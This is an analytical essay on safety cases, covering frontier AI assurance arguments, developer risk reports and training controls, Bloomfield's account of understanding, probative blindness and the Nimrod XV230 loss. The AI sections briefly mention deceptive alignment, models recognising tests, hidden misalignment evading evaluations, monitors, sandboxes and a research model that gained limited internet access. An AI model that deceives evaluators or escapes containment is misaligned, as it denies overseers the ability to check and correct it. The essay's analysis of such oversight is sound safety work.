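They illustrate the process with CBRN weapons. A model can produce information about these weapons because its training data include it, and the data are too extensive for developers to remove every trace. Developers therefore use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model away from harmful ones. Some harmful answers still get through, so developers add *deliberative alignment*, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.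 Training on human ratings can also make a model *sycophantic* (inclined to tell people what they want to hear), and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept this side effect.

The top claim in their diagram is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities. For each, the argument separates the controls applied during development, at deployment and after deployment, and ends in evidence. An assessor could use this arrangement to see, for example, that a developer had monitored a model after release but done nothing about its training data.

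The diagram is an outline for a hypothetical system. Its evidence consists of published research, including a study of filtering training data. Such a study can show that filtering works on the models tested, but not that another developer filtered its own data or that the filter removed enough. Anyone adopting the outline would therefore still have to produce most of the evidence.

Feakins and colleagues also observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If averting the harm has infinite value, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate, and the developer would have to adopt every measure that lowers the probability at all, including not building the model. ALARP can help with the decision only after someone puts a finite value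 on the harm or sets a probability below which the harm can be ignored.

### Four questions from critical systems

Robin Bloomfield, who helped create the Claims-Arguments-Evidence approach, and the computer scientist John Rushby had raised related concerns before the York paper. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they summarise the engineering of a system such as an autopilot in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it meets the requirements and assemble the assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby use four questions about this process to examine frontier AI.

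Hazards lie in the environment, so a model's safety depends on where and how it is used. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI developers draw the system boundary too narrowly, often around the algorithm alone. They would include users, who find unintended uses, and the mechanism for distributing updates. The developer of a general-purpose model can't complete the first five steps without knowing the application, which leaves much of the work to companies that build products on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to those companies.

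Bloomfield and Rushby found that AI safety frameworks say too little about which risks are tolerable and who should decide. Civil aviation, by contrast, requires the worst failures to be so rare that none is expected during the entire life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to consider harms that can occur without malicious intent, such as unemployment caused by systems just good enough to replace people. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues similarly ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm.

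The more harm a system could do, the more rigorous and independent its verification needs to be. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday software, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that everyday techniques do not scale up to provide it. They also report that verification has not been the weak point in modern aviation, and they attribute aircraft accidents caused by system failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could push the nose down. In a cyber inability argument, the tests correspond to verification and the risk models to hazard analysis. If the aviation record is a guide, assessors should spend at least as long looking for missing risk models as checking test scores.

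Bloomfield and Rushby think the confidence required should depend on the decision as well as the system. For example, a week of supervised trials requires less confidence than publishing a model's parameters, which the developer can never recall. When engineers cannot fully trust a component, they normally add a separate, simpler *guard* that checks its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby found that AI companies mostly tried to correct the model by training it further, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

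They accept that much of the traditional process is difficult to apply to AI. The last steps require knowing how an implementation works in every circumstance, and nobody knows this about a large neural network. Of the proposals they reviewed, they single out "guaranteed safe" AI, which would use mathematical models of the world to verify behaviour, but they find that it covers only three of the eight steps. An AI developer who follows their advice will have a better account of the hazards but still no established method for showing that the model avoids them.

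### Does arguing for safety distort inquiry?

Bloomfield, Rushby and the York group want better safety cases, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that developers should be writing them. His 2025 essay is titled *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt believes that safety cases make people reason worse (he says they have bad "epistemic effects") and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

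A team whose task is to argue that a model is safe knows its conclusion before it starts. If one test out of twenty suggests the model is unsafe, the team will look for a flaw in that test and may never check the other nineteen. A team whose task is to report how dangerous the model is has less reason to examine that one test more closely than the rest.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing *paper safety*, which safety engineers have long criticised, where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors had already decided. They argue that developers making a proper safety case gather evidence about risk throughout development. This answers part of the objection, because a team that finds a problem early can still change the model. But the company usually wants to release the model no matter how early it starts writing the safety case,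 so the pressure Greenblatt describes would remain.

Calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case would not remove that pressure either. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses the danger of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, through eight numbered claims. All eight are reassuring, and they include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Either kind of document can thus contain both a safety argument and a list of doubts about it.

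### What companies now do

Anthropic's eight claims combine the types of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished. The claim about covert capabilities is an inability argument. Others are that dangerous misalignment is unlikely or would cause little expected harm, and two are that safeguards would probably limit the damage if such misalignment occurred.

Anthropic argues that the processes it used to train its models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. This argument directly answers the York complaint about timing. It is one of four grounds for concluding that such misalignment is "very unlikely". The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an assessment of the current models' alignment. None of the four supports more than "unlikely" on its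 own, so the conclusion depends on their being at least partly independent. If a model could deceive every available test, at least two of the grounds would be weaker, because earlier models might have escaped detection in the same way.

Anthropic issues these reports alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It first published the policy in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Revising the policy lets the company respond to new evidence, but an assessor must also check which version a safety argument was meant to satisfy. The August report, for example, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

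Google DeepMind organises its commitments around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In September 2025 the company said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level, and that it would extend this to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. A year later Google added "tracked" tiers below its thresholds for CBRN weapons and misalignment, and raised the required security to level 2+ for three types of capability (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The assessors of Gemini 4 Argon compared the model with both the tracked tier and the critical level for CBRN risks. A developer can use a lower tier to tell when it may soon be unable to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the tier does not establish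 how much risk is acceptable once the model reaches the critical level.

OpenAI has moved furthest towards the York position on timing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Eight days earlier, the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

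OpenAI's training safety guidelines call for evidence about three layers of protection, according to 卜's summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The developers check the training data and the scoring programs for flaws that would reward cheating. They contain the model in sandboxes that other staff continually try to break. They also monitor the run, which stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Containment and monitoring are guards of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby wanted, since they don't depend on the model's good behaviour.

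Another member of staff then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. This is the most direct answer to Greenblatt, because someone has the task of reaching the opposite conclusion. The report resembles the *risk case* that Clymer and colleagues had proposed reviewing alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticised that proposal, saying that the UK Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run, but they still need a standard for deciding whether to do so.

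In November OpenAI extended its controls to the rest of a model's life cycle. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The safety documentation for training begins earlier than the risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to laws in California and the European Union. Those processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally.

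A safety case that begins with reinforcement learning still comes after some of the decisions that concern Feakins and colleagues. By the time a reinforcement-learning run starts, the developer has normally chosen the model's architecture and trained it on a huge amount of text. Architecture affects whether people can follow the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and monitors rely partly on reading that reasoning. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and mention a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, whose cause Korbak had worked to identify. If a new architecture hid more of the reasoning, such a safety case could record the weaker monitoring but would come too late to prevent it.

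Wang, Korbak and Balesni wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in the autumn of 2026, a week after the company dismissed them. They deny wrongdoing and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme, and Korbak and Balesni had each been lead author on a published sketch of a frontier safety case. The dissent report depends on employees who know the system well enough to find flaws in an argument and feel free to describe them.

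## What does it mean for a safety case to detach from understanding?

Principle FP.4 in the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" on their sites. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), describes the safety case as the means of demonstrating this. ONR kept the principle in a consultation draft of the next edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft also points out that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe.

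A safety case has *detached* from understanding if it looks complete and coherent but the people who rely on it cannot explain, challenge or correct its reasoning about the real system. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that safety cases are in danger of detaching, and that some may already have done so.

### Bloomfield's argument

The argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. People who decide whether to deploy a system or accept its residual risk should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and take responsibility for it.
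2. The purpose of a safety case is to demonstrate and communicate that understanding.
3. People can have plenty of evidence and a coherent argument without understanding the system.
4. Safety cases set out claims, arguments, evidence and confidence, but usually leave implicit what anyone understands.
5. Haste, complexity, outsourcing, loss of expertise and automation lead organisations to produce documents that their staff do not fully understand.
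6. Therefore a safety case can pass review although the people relying on it do not understand the system, and the danger is growing.
7. Therefore organisations should make understanding an explicit part of their decisions, open to assessment and challenge.

If a safety case can have evidence and coherence without understanding, and reviewers check only for evidence and coherence, then a detached case can pass. Whether this happens often is a factual question about the pressures on organisations. Bloomfield's support for the claim that it does comes mostly from other people's reports on nuclear regulation, software and programming.

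The opening premise also goes further than the regulator's principle. ONR places the duty on the dutyholder, an organisation that might meet it by employing enough specialists, whereas Bloomfield wants the decision-makers themselves to understand the risks. The final recommendation assumes that an organisation can assess understanding without creating another document that nobody understands. Bloomfield proposes two new documents for this assessment and describes the work as preliminary.

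### Elgin's account of understanding

Bloomfield takes an account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, author of *True Enough* (2017). In Elgin's view, people who understand a topic hold a connected body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and lets them draw non-trivial conclusions.

*Grasp* is the ability to use this information. A new engineer at Mill Lane can read in the safety case that the barrier is down at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. An engineer who grasps the argument can also work out that the margin falls to 5 seconds if the speed limit rises to 144 km/h, and will then worry about frost. If an assessor asked only what is written in the safety case, both engineers would give the same answer.

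Elgin also holds that people often understand things through *felicitous falsehoods*, models that are not literally true but are "true enough" for a purpose. The Mill Lane calculation treats every train as travelling at exactly 90 km/h. Few trains do, but slower ones only increase the margin, so the model is true enough to show that the barrier closes in time. It doesn't show that drivers will wait. A goods train at 36 km/h takes 100 seconds to arrive, so the barrier is down for at least 80 seconds first, and an impatient driver may try to go around it. An engineer who understands the model knows that it supports the conclusion about the barrier but not one about drivers.

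An account is *coherent* when its parts are consistent and support one another. Elgin thinks people justify an account by revising its parts to fit each other until they can endorse the whole, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. But a coherent account can still be false. Suppose the site drawing puts the Mill Lane detectors 1,000 metres from the crossing, and the calculation and the signallers' manual both copy that distance, but the contractor installed the detectors at 400 metres. Everything in the file still agrees. A train at 90 km/h would reach the crossing 16 seconds after detection, and the barrier can take 20 seconds to close.

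Engineers therefore have to *tether* the account to the world, in this case by measuring the distance along the track. Elgin explains tethering through *exemplification*. To exemplify a feature, a sample must both have it and stand for it, as a swatch of cloth shows a customer the colour of the whole roll.

A test may not represent what engineers care about. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how the supplier of the Boeing 787's batteries drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The test used a development unit instead of the final design and did not reach the battery's maximum operating temperature. Short circuits later spread from cell to cell in two aircraft.

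A large amount of evidence is not an account either. An engineer could add 10,000 closure times to the Mill Lane log, but if they all came from summer, the engineer would learn nothing about the effect of frost, and the number of entries might reassure a careless reader. Adding claims can even weaken a case. If safety depends on 50 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Following Elgin, Bloomfield prefers fewer facts, with theories that explain how the evidence supports the claims. For example, an engineer with a theory of how cold thickens the grease in the barrier's bearings could estimate the closing time on a night when nobody measured it.

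Elgin doubts that people can easily make up a coherent story, because they usually have to sacrifice something. Their beliefs about the world may fit together but conflict with their beliefs about what counts as good evidence. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested a cement seal by lowering the pressure in a pipe, knowing that a rise would indicate a leak. When the pressure rose, they attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which fluid around the pipe was squeezing it. This explanation was consistent with a sound seal, but accepting it meant they had to stop treating a rise in pressure as a sign of a leak.

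The desire for coherence can also make people slow to recognise something new. Bloomfield borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a *rupture*, when familiar categories stop working and forcing events into them misleads people. Suppose a new, lighter train crosses Mill Lane without triggering the detectors. An engineer who has only seen heavier trains might replace the detectors and record a component fault, when the problem is that the safety case never covered lighter trains.

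### How people lose their grasp of a case

A company that writes a safety case mainly to win approval has little reason to include anything the reviewer will not ask for. Its managers may also stop reading once they see the required parts are there. Rae and Alexander give an example from a home insulation programme that the Australian government launched in 2009, during which four installers died. A lawyer at the inquiry asked the responsible minister about not finding out how high the residual risk was. The minister replied that the next sentence of the briefing described proposals for managing the risks.

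Outsourcing can leave each party believing that the other understands the hazards. In the same programme, external consultants said they had only run a process in which the government department identified risks, while the department said it had hired them for their expertise. The final risk register omitted training, competence and workplace safety. To prevent such gaps, ONR expects a nuclear operator to be an "intelligent customer" for any information others supply for its safety case.

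Even when a contractor is competent, an operator that outsources its safety case may miss what its own engineers would have learned by working on it. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes between difficulty that helps people produce a good case and difficulty they have to overcome to produce one. An engineer who spends a week trying to justify the 20-second closing time may discover the problem with frost, while a week spent formatting diagrams teaches nothing about the barrier. An operator that hands both tasks to a contractor saves two weeks but doesn't learn about the frost problem unless the contractor explains it.

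Readers find it hard to notice what is missing from a long document. One risk assessment for the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, ran to 472 pages and covered only the control system. It left out the failure that eventually occurred, in which the pipe buckled and became hard to cut. The length may not have caused the omission, since investigators thought most analyses of similar equipment probably left it out too. But a manager can easily assume that 472 pages of careful work cover everything.

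Systems can also change or grow faster than people can study them. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and three defence and intelligence bodies, warns that manufacturers build software that greatly exceeds their ability to understand it. It defines understanding as the ability to verify that software works safely and securely in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. It attributes the gap to decades of investing more in producing software than in ways to analyse it. In one of its examples, an unexpected software condition caused twelve F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel and communication systems when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007.

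Operators who cannot examine the software themselves rely on monitoring, lists of components and the manufacturer's attestations of good practice. CISA and its partners consider these useful but insufficient for critical systems. Like a safety case, an attestation can detach from understanding, because an operator can file it without learning anything about how the software behaves.

The agencies support their claim with incidents rather than measurements of the gap, and they were calling for government action to close it. Other US bodies share their concern. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) relates the warning to the agency's own missions. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) reports on a workshop where the vast majority of experts thought that tools for understanding software could improve by a factor of at least 10 to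 100. They also believed that many of the obstacles were not technical. Bloomfield adds that even with a mathematical proof that software is correct, people would still need to know whether the proof's model fits the real system.

Finally, an organisation can keep its tools and documents but lose the people who know how to use them. During the shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from foam that had struck the wing. Boeing had moved the work between offices, and the engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before. The program predicted dangerous damage, but the team believed it overestimated damage and judged the strike acceptable. The strike was far outside the range in which anyone had checked Crater against tests, so the team had little basis for assuming that its estimate was too high.

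### Confidence without grasp

People can also believe they understand a system when they do not. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. In their study, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower.

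People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests the illusion may arise because people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. A signaller who has lowered the Mill Lane barrier a thousand times might feel sure they understand it but be unable to explain what would make it close slowly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests the illusion may also arise because people think they know whatever they can easily look up. A manager with a searchable safety case can easily look up a lot, and so might overestimate how much they know.

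These experiments involved everyday objects, not safety cases, and it isn't certain what the fall in ratings means. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) found in three preregistered studies that people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After explaining a zipper, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. An assessor who becomes less confident after explaining a barrier may therefore just feel less knowledgeable in general, and someone still has to check the explanation itself to find any gaps.

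Seniority may make less difference to this illusion than one would expect. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) measured or manipulated feelings of power in 607 participants across three studies. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

In another experiment, reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, people who explained in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views, while people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. A safety argument is largely a structured list of reasons for a conclusion. If engineers behave as the participants did, they could write one without discovering how little they know about how the system works, unless they also have to explain it.

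#### Probative blindness

A particular safety activity, such as one test or one review, can give people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Rae and Alexander call this property of the activity *probative blindness*.

They identify cases by three signs: somebody carried out the activity, people expected it to provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs did not change. This excludes a test that nobody ran, and a test that revealed a danger that managers then ignored. But a good test of a safe system may also leave beliefs unchanged. To tell the two apart, one has to ask whether the test would have revealed a danger if there had been one. Probability theory expresses this as:

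odds of safety after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass if safe) / *P*(pass if dangerous)

The 787's battery supplier inspected every battery, using scans to look for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scans could not show either defect at the settings used. Suppose that 99% of sound batteries would pass such an inspection, and so would 98% of defective ones. A manager who was 90% sure that a battery was sound should be only 90.1% sure after it passes, so the inspection could not justify a rise to 99%.

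This kind of confidence can build up as companies reuse each other's work. Thales, which designed the battery system, used the battery supplier's findings in its analysis, and Boeing relied on Thales's analysis in its own. US regulators then reviewed Boeing's assessment knowing that three companies had already found the battery safe. All of these reviews depended on the same few tests, although each looked like independent support.

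Rae and Alexander studied only four disasters, which they chose partly because the investigations were detailed. They suggest seven conditions that encourage probative blindness, including strong prior belief in safety, a focus on compliance and a lack of time to fix problems. They present these as tentative hypotheses because they inferred them with hindsight. They also examined no projects that ended well, so their cases show that probative blindness happens, but not how common it is.

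### Does one person have to understand the whole system?

Nobody could approve a nuclear plant if Bloomfield required the person approving it to understand all of it in detail. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, concludes that most people's grasp of how things work is coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be very different. Science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand.

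According to Bloomfield, the decision maker relies partly on personal expertise and partly on an account that others provide, and needs to understand the risks only well enough to make the decision. Bloomfield leaves for future work the question of how to represent understanding spread across several roles or organisations.

A team can understand a system that none of its members fully understands, but only if someone understands how the parts interact, as frost and faster trains do at Mill Lane. The members also have to know who understands what. The Australian department and its consultants each assumed the other had the expertise, so adding people to the programme would not have helped.

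Engineers can also design a system so that people need to understand less of it. In the 2025 presentation, Bloomfield recommends guards, simple protective devices that AI developers have been slow to adopt. Suppose the railway installs a signal far enough from the barrier for a train to stop, and the signal stays red until the barrier is down. The engineer no longer has to know everything that could slow the barrier, but does have to understand the signal.

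### Can a case be sound if its reader does not understand it?

A system can be safe even when its safety case is detached from understanding. If the Mill Lane argument is valid and its premises are true, the barrier will be down in time whether or not the manager who signed the approval could follow the arithmetic. A well-supported account is more likely than an unsupported one to describe a safe system, so Bloomfield's claim that a persuasive but poorly understood account can be as problematic as an unsupported one is too strong when applied to a single decision.

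The manager's approval, however, is very weak evidence, because a manager who can't follow the argument would probably have signed a flawed one too. The battery scan has the same weakness. A director who trusts a capable engineer may still make a good decision, but the director's confidence should depend on evidence of the engineer's competence and honesty, not on how convincing the document seems.

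The lack of understanding matters more after approval. If the railway raises the speed limit, someone has to reopen the safety case, but a manager who never understood why 90 km/h was important has no reason to do so. An operator who will modify a system for 30 years needs people who can tell when the argument no longer applies, whereas someone buying a sealed product with a fixed use might reasonably accept an expert's word.

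### How can detachment be told apart from an ordinary error?

Engineers who understand a system still make mistakes, so finding a false claim in a safety case doesn't show that the case has detached. Gaps are unavoidable too, since *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete. Detachment shows in how people respond when someone questions the case or shows them a problem. An assessor at Mill Lane could test for it as follows.

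| The assessor's challenge | Response after an ordinary error | Response if the case has detached |
|---|---|---|
| "What happens if trains run at 144 km/h?" | The engineer calculates a travel time of 25 seconds and sees that the margin is too small | The engineer searches the report for an answer |
| "All the closures in your log are from summer." | The engineer says which claim this weakens and arranges winter tests | The engineer replies that the last assessor accepted the log |
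| "The detectors are 400 metres away." | The engineer recalculates and closes the crossing | The engineer corrects the drawing and leaves the conclusion unchanged |

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, gave a limit of 1% in its specification and 3% in its results. The discrepancy could be a slip or a sign of detachment. To find out, an assessor would have to ask the team which limit the hazard requires and why, and what they would change if it was 1%.

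This distinction is hard to apply after an accident, because people who know the outcome tend to see every wrong belief as a failure to understand. Rae and Alexander accept that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight. Assessors therefore need to test understanding beforehand. Bloomfield suggests giving reviewers plausible but logically flawed arguments, or asking them to retell a formal argument as a coherent narrative, but has not yet reported trials of either method.

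Heck recommends preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions before they see the results, to expose illusions of understanding. The Mill Lane engineer could likewise write down, before the first frost, how long the barrier will take to close at −10°C. If the engineer predicts 22 seconds and the barrier takes 26, the engineer can look for the assumption that caused the error. An engineer who cannot offer any prediction, or any reason for one, probably does not understand the claim that the barrier closes within 20 seconds.

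## What does the record show about safety cases in practice?

The best-documented example of a detached safety case concerns the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, investigated the accident and the safety case for almost two years and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

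### The fire

Eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft, its crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, declared a Mayday and began to descend. The last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

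In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave explained that the Nimrod's crew had no chance of controlling the fire. It started low in the fuselage, in a bay that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Pipes at 400 degrees ran through the same bay.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reprints the Review's executive summary, which traces the danger to three stages of design. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying hot air from the engines, in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling system that drew on the duct in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. After these changes, fuel could reach a very hot pipe during flight.

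### How the safety case was made

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had begun work on the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and carried out the first two of its three phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost £400,000.

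The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the regulator's current guide for people who write safety cases, compares the safety case document with the aircraft.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fire in the zone | The zone had neither detection nor suppression |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | The duct was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply the extra cooling |
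| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every part |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| No mention of the danger from a fuel valve just in front of the bay | Fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and seep back into the fuselage further aft |

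The figure for leaks was far too low. If it meant one leak per million flying hours for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. The gap would be smaller if the figure applied to each coupling, but the Military Aviation Authority still judges it far too optimistic.

People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected several of these statements from memory. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The complete version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. The false statement about fire suppression may have done further harm. The Military Aviation Authority points out that a reader who believes a strong safeguard exists has less reason to think hard about the hazard.

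BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning nobody had rated the risk. The two groups overlapped. Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire around the cross-feed duct, was in both.

Haddon-Cave found that at meetings in 2004 BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state, and gave the impression that the work was complete. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73, a fire risk that nobody had properly assessed, as "Tolerable".

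According to Haddon-Cave, everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they saw the safety case as a way of documenting what they already knew. Those 30 years were real evidence, but much of the flying took place before British Aerospace added the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and before the RAF began using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

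### What the inquiry established and what it inferred

The evidence against the safety case itself is very strong, and it does not depend on the loss of XV230. Anyone could compare the safety case's statements with the aircraft, and the records showed which hazards were open and who had signed.

The cause of the fire is less certain, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, though they had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. A leaking coupling was the next most likely source. The RAF's board of inquiry had considered the two sources equally probable, but Haddon-Cave had new evidence.

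This uncertainty affects what engineers should learn from the accident. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called it a "pure technical failure" in which leaking fuel met a hot pipe. The Military Aviation Authority instead emphasises that the valve and the duct may both have worked as designed. If they did, engineers could have found the danger only by looking at the bay as a whole and asking what could flow into it. Listing components and estimating how often each fails would not have revealed it.

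Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This inference is reasonable, but a better team would have had to identify the hazard, persuade the ministry to pay for a remedy or restrict refuelling, and get this done before September 2006. The hazard was discoverable, since the RAF already had records of leaks and overflows, but nobody can know how quickly the ministry would have acted.

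The explanation for the poor work is more tentative. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a defence logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while reorganising repeatedly. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot", but officials dismissed the warning as crew-room emotion. The leader of the Nimrod project team reported feeling "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed a tier of senior oversight. Haddon-Cave judged that these pressures contributed significantly to the accident. The timing and the interviews support this, but the chapter does not compare the Nimrod team with teams that faced the same cuts and produced better safety cases. Aerossurance similarly criticises the Review for not justifying well its claim that "business" principles contributed.

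Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thinks the Review's conclusions and its naming of individuals leave no doubt about its independence. Pennington also points out that the Review had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and used some staff on loan from the ministry, all of which could have led to a lenient report.

### Twelve faults and a rejected name

Haddon-Cave went on to list twelve faults in military safety cases generally.

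| Fault | Haddon-Cave's complaint |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Authors pad documents to justify invoices and give them a "thud factor" |
| Obscure language | Readers struggle to understand the text |
| Wood for the trees | Minor hazards receive as much attention as catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | Authors of cases for old aircraft dig up decades-old design papers |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants write about aircraft they may never have seen |
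| Lack of operator input | Authors do not consult the crews and maintainers who know most |
| Disproportionate cost | The price bears no relation to the risk |
| Ignoring age | Authors describe the aircraft as designed, not as it has worn |
| Compliance only | Authors follow a set format and give the answer the customer wants |
| Audits of process | Auditors check procedures and not the substance |
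| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking why it might not be |
| Not living documents | Nobody consults the case after its completion |

The Nimrod safety case had most of these faults. According to Aerossurance, Haddon-Cave said that "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases had them too. This is an experienced investigator's judgement rather than a count, so it does not show whether the Nimrod case was typical or unusually bad.

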